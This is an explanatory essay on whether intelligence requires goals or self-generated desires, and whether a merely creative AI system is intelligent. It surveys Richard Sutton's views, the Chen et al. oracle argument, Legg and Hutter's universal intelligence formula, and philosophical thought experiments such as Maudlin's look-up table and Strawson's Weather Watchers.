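# Whether intelligence requires self-generated desires, and whether a merely creative system is intelligent

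## The dispute over goals, desires and intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a system must have goals or desires to count as intelligent. Some hold that a program which only carries out other people's aims is skilled but not intelligent, however inventive its output. Others equate intelligence with competence and treat desire as a separate matter. The dispute is partly about definitions, since the same program can meet one definition of intelligence and fail another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet observed that scientists had not agreed on a single definition.

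Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks intelligence requires goals. "You have to have goals or you're just a behaving system," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton*. He thinks large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have no goals.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argue in a *Nature* commentary that these same models are already generally intelligent. They grant that the models do not form independent goals or start anything unprompted. "But intelligence does not require autonomy," they write, in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi,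 which they imagine as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked.

The two sides disagree about language models, but their principles don't quite contradict each other. Sutton requires a system to have a goal, and Chen and his co-authors deny that the goal has to originate with the system. A chess program has the goal of winning but didn't choose it, so it could satisfy both principles.

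A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, meaning a program with very many adjustable values, that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions bring more reward. A program learning backgammon might get one point for a win and nothing for a loss, with no human games to copy. Sutton describes the process to Patel as a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues throughout life. Developers often combine the two methods, for instance by rewarding an LLM for correct answers to mathematics problems, which is one reason it is hard to say whether an LLM has a goal. A human designer usually picks the reward, so even in reinforcement learning the program's goal usually comes from outside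 it.

Chen and his co-authors start by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The philosopher Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) defines it more loosely, as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across many tasks. Neither definition mentions goals, but goals may still be relevant if deciding what is worth doing is itself one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. Will Conner, the reader who copied out the passage on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets new situations, an ability that Chen and his co-authors leave off the list.

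### Four questions

People who argue about this tend to run together at least four questions:

1. Does intelligence require having a goal at all?
2. Does intelligence require making one's own goals?
3. Is creativity enough for intelligence?
4. Does creativity itself require goals or desires?

Someone can consistently hold that intelligence requires self-generated desires and that a merely creative system is not intelligent. Other combinations of views are more constrained. If intelligence requires goals and creativity can occur without them, then creativity isn't enough for intelligence, because a creative system without goals would be a counterexample. Anyone who wants to keep the goal requirement and still call every creative system intelligent has to hold that creativity also requires goals.

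Much of the argument concerns merely creative systems, which produce new and valuable things in pursuit of goals that others set and that the systems cannot revise. These systems meet the requirement that an intelligent system have a goal, but they might not meet a requirement that it make its own goals, depending on what counts as making them.

### Goals and desires

Here, a goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it serves another goal. Even a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this sense, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent for that reason, so those who say that goals are necessary for intelligence need not think them sufficient.

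Desire is a lasting state that moves its holder towards something, but philosophers differ on what else it involves. The most widely held theory, according to the entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes dispositions to act the only essential feature. On this view, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm feelings about tea merely accompany the desire. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes two rival theories, one that makes pleasure the essence of desire and one that gives that role to openness to learning from reward.

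These theories differ on what a machine would need to have desires. If a desire is a stable disposition to act, a machine with a goal is close to having a desire. If desire is fundamentally about pleasure, a machine that feels nothing has no desires, however it behaves. The theory built on reward-based learning is harder to apply, because engineers already build machines that learn from a quantity they call reward, and it is an open question whether this is reward in the theory's sense.

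List offers a way to proceed without settling this dispute. He calls something an intentional agent if it can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he would count a system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way. A sceptic will reply that describing a machine as wanting something can be useful even if the description is false.

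Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues, with some caveats, that a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. This well-known claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, bears on the dispute less than it may seem to. It separates a system's capability from its goals, but leaves open whether a system with no goals could be intelligent, and whether an intelligent system must have had any part in choosing its goal.

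### Four degrees of making one's own goals

"Its own goals" can mean several things, and much of the talking past each other happens here. Suppose a family hires a cook.

On her first day, the family asks her to serve lentil soup at seven. She decides whether to use the pressure cooker or the big pot, and whether to start at five or at six. She is choosing the means to a goal that the family set.

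Then she finds that there are no onions. Her behaviour is now organised around getting some. She looks up when the shop closes, walks there, and tries a neighbour when she finds it shut. She has formed a subgoal without anyone telling her to get onions. It is a subgoal because it depends on the soup, so if the family cancels dinner, she stops looking.

After a month, the family tells her only to keep the household well fed and leaves the rest to her. She bakes bread one day, plans the week's meals another, and teaches herself to fillet fish on a quiet afternoon. She now chooses among tasks, but they all serve a fixed higher objective that she did not pick and does not question. Someone watching her for a week might still well say that she sets her own goals.

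A year later she has come to care about reviving her grandmother's recipes, and she keeps cooking them even when the family would rather eat something else. She has revised her final goals, the things she pursues for their own sake. This is the most demanding of the four degrees.

The example may make machines look better able to revise their goals than they are. A human cook has a life outside the job, and so has other final goals that can compete with the one she was given. A program may have nothing outside its assignment that could lead it to revise its goal.

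Other writers divide the same range into fewer categories. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates weak autonomy, using one's own judgement to pursue goals that someone else defined, from strong autonomy, setting one's own goals and values. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional, with generating one's own goals as only a part of it. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, a cognitive scientist who writes as luccogzest distinguishes derived goals from top-level ones. Planning a trip produces derived goals, such as buying a ticket and packing a bag, while the top-level goal, the wish to travel, comes from elsewhere in the mind.

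luccogzest's own example shows where a two-way division gets difficult. A household robot is vacuuming when it detects that its owner has collapsed, so it stops and calls for medical help. luccogzest counts this as a new top-level goal because calling for help does nothing for the carpet. But if the designers gave the robot a standing objective to keep its owner safe, it has only switched tasks under that objective, as the cook does when she bakes instead of planning meals. We can't tell from the emergency alone which description is right. We would need to know whether the robot could ever stop caring about its owner's safety, or start caring about something that no standing objective covers.

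Separating these degrees of goal-making removes some of the disagreement. Hardly anyone disputes that current systems form subgoals. luccogzest, who thinks they lack motivation of their own, accepts that many of them break tasks down, check their progress and revise their plans. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also grants them some skill at dividing up tasks, but finds them predominantly reactive, driven by prompts, preset objectives or reward functions. So anyone who says intelligence requires making one's own goals, and wants this to exclude these systems, must mean either choosing among tasks or revising final goals. These are very different requirements, and many people seldom meet the second.

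### Definitions of intelligence

The dispute mainly involves five families of definition. The most influential in AI research ties intelligence to achieving goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions and condensed them into one sentence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They reason that success implies an objective of some kind, but their definition does not specify what the objective is or where it came from.

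Chen and his co-authors hold a second kind of view, which identifies intelligence with breadth of competence. Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of their commentary that they look for ability across many domains, including mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objects to measuring skill alone. He distinguishes the skill a system already has from its ability to acquire new skills, and his own proposal emphasizes how efficiently it acquires them. The physicist David Deutsch emphasizes the capacity to create new explanations. Some theorists of mind and life argue that intelligence grows out of a living thing's need to keep itself going, which means that things can go well or badly for it.

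Only the last of these assumes from the start that the system has a purpose of its own. The others can at least be stated without that assumption, though their defenders sometimes argue that such a purpose follows from them.

### The standard definition of creativity

Most psychologists agree on a definition of creativity, but not on a definition of intelligence. Under the standard definition, which *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) takes from a 2012 article by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, creativity requires both originality and effectiveness. Originality alone is not enough, because a random string of letters may be new but is still worthless. Kant made the same point when he remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

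The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) notes that Newton's discovery of calculus was creative even though Leibniz also made it, so a creative idea need be new only to the person who has it. Whether the idea must also be effective is more contested. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird maintain that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it failed as torture because it killed its victims at once.

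The standard definition of creativity does not mention goals, desires or how the product came to be. Some philosophers think this is a mistake and add an agency condition, under which only what an agent makes, or makes intentionally, can be creative. Pearson and colleagues report that Berys Gaut denies that a tree with an elegant canopy acts creatively, because it has no desires or beliefs and so does not act at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agency condition has a handful of supporters, and many theorists never mention it, including all the psychologists the encyclopedia cites.

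Whether creativity requires agency affects how well it serves as evidence of intelligence. Evolution has produced wings and eyes, which are highly original and effective, and a few theorists call it creative. If they are right, either evolution is intelligent or creativity is not enough for intelligence. If creativity requires agency, evolution does not count as creative and the problem goes away. But creativity is then poor evidence in this argument, because one would need to know that a system was an agent before calling its work creative.

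### What a test should measure

The dispute affects how people assess advanced AI. If intelligence is breadth of competence, the right test is a wide range of hard problems. If it is efficiency in learning, the problems have to be unfamiliar, and what the system has already practised matters as much as its score. In both cases the examiner supplies a task, and therefore a goal, so an ordinary test can't show whether the system would have found anything to do without one.

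Presgraves (2026) argues in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* that existing measures overlook what a system does between assignments. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, estimates how long a task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. He argues that this captures how far a system gets once someone has given it a task, and that a system could score very well while doing nothing the rest of the time. His scale scores systems separately when they are working with a user and when they are idle. To reach the upper levels when idle, a system must stay active for reasons that come from its own internal state, after the tester has removed every prompt, schedule and outside event. Presgraves is the only rater and developed one of the systems he rates, so his scores carry little weight, but the distinction between assigned and self-initiated activity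 doesn't depend on them.

Someone who sides with Chen and his co-authors can accept the distinction, say that the idle test measures something other than intelligence, and still have a reason to run it. Johnson reports that Chen and his co-authors think the growing autonomy of AI systems makes responsible design and shared governance urgent, even though it doesn't make the systems more intelligent.

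## Richard Sutton's claim that language models lack a goal

In September 2025, Richard Sutton told Patel that LLM developers were starting in the wrong place. He said their models imitate what people have written, and nothing in that setup defines success. His argument is mainly about learning. A system that keeps learning while it works needs some way to tell whether what it just did was right, but a chatbot gets no signal about whether it should have said what it did. Without a goal, Sutton said, "There's no right thing to say," so the system has no ground truth against which to check what it has learned.

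In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is whatever brings reward. A program can start with knowledge from people, act on it, and find out whether it was any good. Sutton doesn't think imitating human text counts as "prior knowledge" in this sense. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth about something, and he thinks the LLM setup contains no such truth.

Suppose a program that only predicts text is continuing the record of a chess game between two weak players. The best prediction may well be a blunder, since weak players blunder often. A program rewarded for winning would look for a good move instead. The text predictor isn't failing at anything when it writes the blunder, which is roughly what Sutton means when he says a language model has no right thing to say.

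### Patel's replies

Patel answered that LLMs do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). "That's not a goal," Sutton replied. "It doesn't change the world." The model's predictions have no influence on which tokens arrive.

This is a fair description of a model learning from a fixed body of text. It fits a model in use less well, because the model then writes tokens that affect what the user says next. Sutton's reply still has some merit. Training does reduce the model's prediction errors, but that aim belongs to the training procedure, and the finished network only produces predictions.

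Patel also questioned the claim about ground truth, suggesting that next-token prediction means guessing what comes next and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. The training text contains the right answer about what some person wrote, but not about what would happen if the model said the same thing. When Patel pointed out that one can ask a model how a user is likely to respond, Sutton granted that it would give an answer, but said the model would not change if the user then responded differently.

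Patel's best reply was that a model trained with rewards on hard mathematics problems seemed to have the goal of getting them right. One such model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton said that mathematics was different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves. He then conceded that these systems can have a goal in mathematics and are "in some way given that goal to find the proof".

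This concession weakens the general claim quite a lot, because Sutton accepts that at least one language model has a goal. People gave it that goal, and he doesn't treat this as a reason to discount it.

Sutton also did not rule out building something intelligent on an LLM. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with human knowledge and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this didn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in his experience, researchers who start with human knowledge get attached to it, and methods that rely on computation and learning overtake them.

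### McCarthy's definition and the thermostat

Sutton's definition of intelligence comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who described it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes strong arms and sharp teeth, which also help an animal achieve its goals. *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) quotes a 2007 article in which McCarthy admitted that researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

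The definition also leaves open what it is to have a goal. Sutton addressed this in a short 2016 note, which the researcher Andy Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Like List, Sutton draws on Daniel Dennett, and he calls a system goal-seeking if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on who is observing it. Sutton kept this view in a 2020 journal article on McCarthy's definition, according to a reader's notes titled *sutton2020john*.

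His example is a thermostat. If someone opens a window in January, a resident who thinks of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees can predict that the heating will come on and run for longer than usual, without knowing what is inside the box. But if the heating fails to come on, the technician who repairs it has to think about the sensor and the wiring, and it won't help him to know what the thermostat is "trying" to do. So whether the thermostat has a goal depends on the observer.

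Sutton told Patel that something is intelligent if it can achieve goals, which, taken literally, makes a thermostat intelligent. McCarthy's definition is more naturally read as allowing degrees of intelligence. A thermostat's computation amounts to comparing two temperatures, so it has very little of the ability McCarthy had in mind.

The 2016 note makes Sutton's 2025 claim harder to defend. If having a goal depends on which description is useful, then saying that LLMs have no goals means that it is never more useful to describe them by their outcomes. That may be true of the program that continued the chess record. We would predict its next move from how such records usually go, and we'd do badly if we assumed it was trying to win. But the note gives no reason to expect the same of every language model, regardless of its training or task.

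### Legg and Hutter's measure

Dennett's idea helps determine when a system has a goal, but it doesn't measure how intelligent the system is. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turn a definition close to McCarthy's into a formula. They first have to decide how an agent learns what its goal is. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would limit the test to agents that understand language. So they use rewards, as animal trainers do. At every step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well things are going, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

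One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if she is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change her guess.

The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ in a very large set. The terms have the following meanings:

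- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only admit environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.
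- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity in this sense, because a very short program can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight.
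- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 1 and weight 1/2, and a more complex one with K = 3 and weight 1/8. Agent A is very good in the simple environment and poor in the complex one, while agent B is mediocre in the simple one and very good in the complex one.

| | Simple environment (weight 0.5) | Complex environment (weight 0.125) | Total |
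|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 | 0.4625 |
| Agent B | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 | 0.3625 |

B has the higher plain average reward, 0.7 to 0.5, but A scores higher on the measure because it gives the simple environment four times as much weight.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, even though we tend to associate intelligence with coping with complexity. Their reason is that an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that reasons this way will do well in simple environments, and the weights raise its score for that. They also count against narrow specialists. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores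 very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among a great many, and Deep Blue can't do anything in the others.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. So the formula is more useful for making a definition precise than for grading actual machines.

No term in the measure refers to who chose the rewards. In the coin game, the dollar could come from a psychologist or a casino, and V would be the same. The reward always comes from the environment, so an agent gets no credit for choosing its own goal, and could even score lower for doing so. A player might get bored with winning dollars and start guessing in the pattern 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 because she likes how it looks. She would have revised her final goal, and her score would go down. Anyone who thinks that revising one's final goals is a mark of intelligence will have to reject this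 measure, or at least supplement it.

Legg and Hutter briefly consider an agent with no objective. They allow that it might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they set the possibility aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and would have no practical consequence. Sutton, by contrast, holds that a system without goals has no intelligence.

### Goals that come from someone else

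Sutton's own account of reward also places few limits on where goals come from. When Patel asked what the reward function of a general learning agent would be, Sutton said, "The reward function is arbitrary." He explained that for a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He thought there should also be some reward for understanding one's environment better, a reward that a system could compute from its own learning. But he offered this as an addition, not as what makes a system intelligent.

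This fits with his earlier work. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup hypothesised that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and the abilities that go with it, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). So Sutton's view requires a system to have a goal, but not to have generated its final goal itself.

Sutton does expect an intelligent system to make its own subgoals, and he has a theory of how it can. A chess player finds out whether she has won only at the end of the game, which is too late to help much in judging her twelfth move. In temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped develop, the program keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out. If it captures a knight and its estimated chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the increase acts as an immediate reward for the capture. The program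 learns to go after knights, although nobody told it to, because capturing them has tended to lead to wins. Sutton told Patel that someone building a company over ten years learns in the same way from signs of progress.

Sutton has put more weight on this in 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he showed the MIT audience a video of a baby going from one toy to another. The baby wants to know what it can do with a piece of string, or whether it can get a toy to make the same sound again. Sutton argued that "We have to create our own sub-problems," since nobody could build all of them in beforehand. According to The Tech, he regards this kind of play as a core part of intelligence. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he proposed letting the agent define all of its sub-problems itself, according to the journalist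 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

Sutton wants a machine that resembles a hired cook who decides on their own to learn how to fillet fish. He doesn't ask for a machine that comes to care about something other than its assigned job. According to The Tech, the agent in his proposed design generates its sub-problems in pursuit of reward, and that reward is there from the start. Sutton told his MIT audience that he could not yet show them large-scale examples of the design, mainly because there are no reliable methods for continual learning.

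Some people read McCarthy's definition as being about a system's own goals. The obvious objection is that a servant can show intelligence in pursuing someone else's goal. A butler might arrange a dinner for forty guests, two of whom are not on speaking terms. He works out a seating plan and finds a replacement when the cellist cancels. The dinner was his employer's idea, and he may privately think it a waste of money, but it would be strange to say that he therefore showed no intelligence.

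One could reply that the butler serves his employer's goals because of goals of his own, such as keeping his job, so he isn't an example of intelligence without goals of one's own. That seems right, but we can see how intelligently he handled the dinner without knowing his private goals. If he had none and simply liked doing what he was told, we would probably find him odd but no less clever. Sutton can accept all of this, because his position doesn't require the butler's goal to originate with the butler.

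### Reinforcement learning and Sutton's statements in 2026

If a goal can come from outside, it matters that developers now train LLMs with rewards as well as on text. For example, a model might learn to write code by earning a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. During that training, there is a right thing to write, in exactly Sutton's sense. He can't easily object that the reward is artificial or that engineers picked it, since he thinks reward functions are arbitrary.

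The finished model also meets his 2016 criterion fairly well. Suppose a user asks it to fix a bug. It edits a file and runs the tests, two of them fail, and it tries a different edit. The user can predict this behaviour by supposing that the model is trying to get the tests to pass, much as the resident predicted that the heating would come on. A description of the model's billions of numerical weights would not help her. The case is weaker when the model is chatting, because it is often unclear what outcome it is working towards. So whether an LLM has a goal may depend on what it is doing.

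Sutton's recent statements are closer to this than his remarks to Patel were. In a speech described in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output as it runs, can produce new things but can't tell which of them are good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* dates the speech to June 2026. He also listed systems with additional features that make them "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. A clear goal, such as a program that runs successfully, can supply the evaluation that imitation lacks. Including Claude Code is hard to reconcile with the view that language models as such have no goals, though it fits well with the concession about mathematics.

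Sutton's main complaint is now that LLMs don't learn while people are using them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he still called having a goal a central part of the mind. But when the hosts asked what was wrong with today's assistants, he answered, "Their weights never change," meaning the network's adjustable values. He added that a program can plan a mathematical proof because it already knows what each step will do, whereas in most of life an agent has to learn what its actions lead to. When he and Javed founded the company Oak Lab in July, he wrote that intelligence "is created and maintained from run-time experience", according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Patel's summary of the strongest case for Sutton's position, written after their interview, is also based on learning on the job and doesn't mention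 goals.

The complaint about learning has exceptions too. The hosts of the Sequoia Capital podcast brought up Cursor's code-completion model, whose weights the company updates using data from its users. Javed accepted this as continual learning but thought it inefficient, because a single user can't teach the model something specific to her.

A system can have a goal without learning. A thermostat never learns, yet Sutton was happy to say that, to the person who lives with it, it has a goal. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require the weights to change either. Its agent chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, so a network with fixed weights could score well by making good use of what it had seen earlier in the conversation. Javed grants that new context changes a model's state, but thinks this is no substitute for updating the weights. He and Sutton may be right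 that a system needs to update its weights to cope with a world too big for anyone to describe in advance. That would be a reason to think today's models are limited, but it would apply just as much to a system that had chosen all its own goals.

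## An oracle that only answers questions

Sutton requires an intelligent system to have a goal, though other people can supply it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, seem to require less. They think an oracle that only ever answers questions would be intelligent, so waiting for a prompt would not disqualify a chatbot.

Suppose a hospital has an oracle, a machine that only answers questions. It gives a doctor the right diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, correctly answers the finance office's question about pension law, and gives a porter the first explanation of entropy he has ever understood. From midnight until six nobody asks it anything, and it does nothing. Most people would probably call it highly intelligent, and few would change their minds on learning that it is idle at night.

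### Judging intelligence by behaviour

Whether real systems resemble the oracle is a separate question, and Chen and his co-authors need evidence to answer it. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do and by the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. The evidence builds up, and no single test settles the matter. They want us to judge machines the same way. They work from clear cases rather than an exact line. People have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good its arithmetic.

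Johnson lists three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly enough to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in a text conversation. The middle tier is expert performance, which includes gold medals at olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. In February 2026 Chen and his co-authors judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. For the lowest, they could cite a 2025 experiment at their own university in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

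An oracle could in principle pass all three if someone asked it the right questions, but for a revolutionary discovery, thinking of the question may be most of the work.

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks Chen and his co-authors change their standard during the argument. They define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but then call it biased towards humans to require control of a body. A disembodied alien who talks to us by radio might well be intelligent, he says, but it would lack general intelligence as they define it. One could also say that the oracle might be intelligent but lacks general intelligence, if setting goals is one of those cognitive tasks.

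### Whether general intelligence includes forming goals

Will Conner thinks that forming new goals may well be part of general intelligence, and he was shocked at how briefly the commentary dealt with the idea. After introducing the oracle, the commentary says that humans have both intelligence and autonomy but that we shouldn't conflate the two, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner replies that neither remark is a reason to think general intelligence is possible without autonomy, and he would ask a student who wrote this for more argument.

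He is right about the remarks. The oracle itself is meant as a counterexample, so it is an argument of a sort, but it works better against the claim that intelligence requires autonomy than against the claim that *general* intelligence does. Conner objects that the authors switch between these claims when they discuss aliens and brains in vats.

A better reply is that working out which goals are worth having is different from adopting them. Suppose a river floods a town and the mayor asks the oracle what to do first. It answers that the dialysis patients on the east bank will be in danger by evening, and that she should send boats to them before dealing with the bridge. Nobody had mentioned the dialysis patients, so the oracle has identified a new goal in a novel situation, and the mayor has adopted it. If she hadn't asked, the oracle would have said nothing and let the patients die. That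 would be a terrible failing in a mayor, but it is much less clear that it is a failure of intelligence.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* agrees with Conner and goes further. The commenter argues that we call an answer intelligent only relative to a goal it serves, and that the intelligence belongs to the system only if the goal does too. On this view, in an open-ended situation where nobody has specified a task, a system that can't come up with goals offers only a set of abilities, and the intelligence belongs to the user who chooses among them. The commenter adds that Delphi is a bad example, because its oracle was believed to have divine purposes and merely chose to wait for questions.

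The point about Delphi is historically fair, but Chen and his co-authors stipulate what they mean by the oracle. The rest of the argument doesn't fit the butler, who used his own skill to seat forty guests at someone else's dinner. It doesn't fit the flood either, because the oracle comes up with the option that matters, so the mayor isn't picking from a menu. Another commenter on Leiter Reports answers that reasoning models already appear to set subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and that companies don't want deployed models to develop unpredictable goals. If that is right, models lack independent goals because of a product decision rather than a limit of the technology, but they still fall short for anyone who thinks intelligence requires such goals.

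### A look-up table with the same answers

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacks the method instead. In principle, someone could write down every possible question up to some length and put a good answer next to each. This look-up table would answer typed questions as well as any oracle. Maudlin says on Daily Nous that no one would call the table intelligent, although the people who filled it in were. So intelligence can't just be a matter of giving good answers.

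Nobody could build the table, because a keyboard of 30 keys allows more than 10^147 possible questions of 100 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin thinks the size is irrelevant, since he only wants to show that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent, and he does show this. But the size matters if we treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than as its definition. A machine that fits in a building can't store an answer to every possible question, so if it answers ten thousand new questions well, it must be working out the answers somehow.

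Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but he thinks we should also consider everything else we know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree, but if she learns that many people have been making convincing fake fruit, she should no longer trust a glance. He thinks that knowing engineers built a language model should make us similarly cautious about calling it intelligent, and that knowing someone is human is equally relevant as evidence for their intelligence.

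Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further. He writes that we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know that language models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. He argues that this mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence. He would accept general intelligence in a machine only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour. This seems too strong. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would still be intelligent. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing how it solves a given problem. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

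The table doesn't support the view that intelligence requires goals. Suppose we connected it to a motor and a battery gauge, so that it rolled to a charger whenever its power ran low. It would now have a goal, in the way a thermostat does, but its answers would be no more intelligent, because it still wouldn't work them out.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that a definition based on tasks can't separate intelligence from mimicry, just as "yellowish metal" can't separate gold from pyrite. He thinks computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so they simulate intelligence the way a stage magician simulates magic. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and he denies that any computer can do this. Feser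 is another critic whose objection isn't really about goals, because a being that had this capacity but spoke only when spoken to would seem to meet his definition.

In their response, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that current models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks. They count autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for AGI. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it with new photographs too, but that doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human raters about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, the humans tended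 to hold back and the models gave confident verdicts.

They cite Legg and Hutter for those standards, but Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't raise an agent's score for choosing its own goal. It does lower the score of an agent that is inert. An agent that waits for questions gets little reward in environments where nobody asks any, so an oracle would score badly in many of them unless a person acted on its answers.

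P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, thinks the question is flawed. Human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", and the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat them as one thing. So current AI may have human-level intelligence in one sense and lack it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. On this view the oracle has most of the abilities but no initiative, and part of the argument is about which abilities count as intelligence. But it is still a substantive question whether anything could have the other abilities without initiative, or without wanting anything at all.

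### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson invented a purer case than an oracle, which at least answers questions. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, but they can't move, speak or affect anything around them, and they aren't even disposed to try.

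Suppose a Weather Watcher works out, after years of looking at the sky, that a certain kind of cloud means hail within the hour. She seems clearly intelligent. Yet she has no goals in the sense used here, because she has no behaviour to organise around them.

The Watcher does have desires, and may badly want it to rain. Strawson was arguing against the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, so he needed beings who want things but can't do anything about them. His example supports the possibility of intelligence without action, but leaves open whether there could be intelligence without desire. To test that, we would have to imagine a Watcher who draws the right conclusions about hail but doesn't care about the weather or about being right, which is harder. It's unclear why she would attend to the clouds rather than the grass, or follow a line of thought to its end. Perhaps a Watcher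 needs an interest in the weather to keep thinking, or perhaps we struggle to imagine one without it only because our own attention depends on interest.

### Selecting what is relevant

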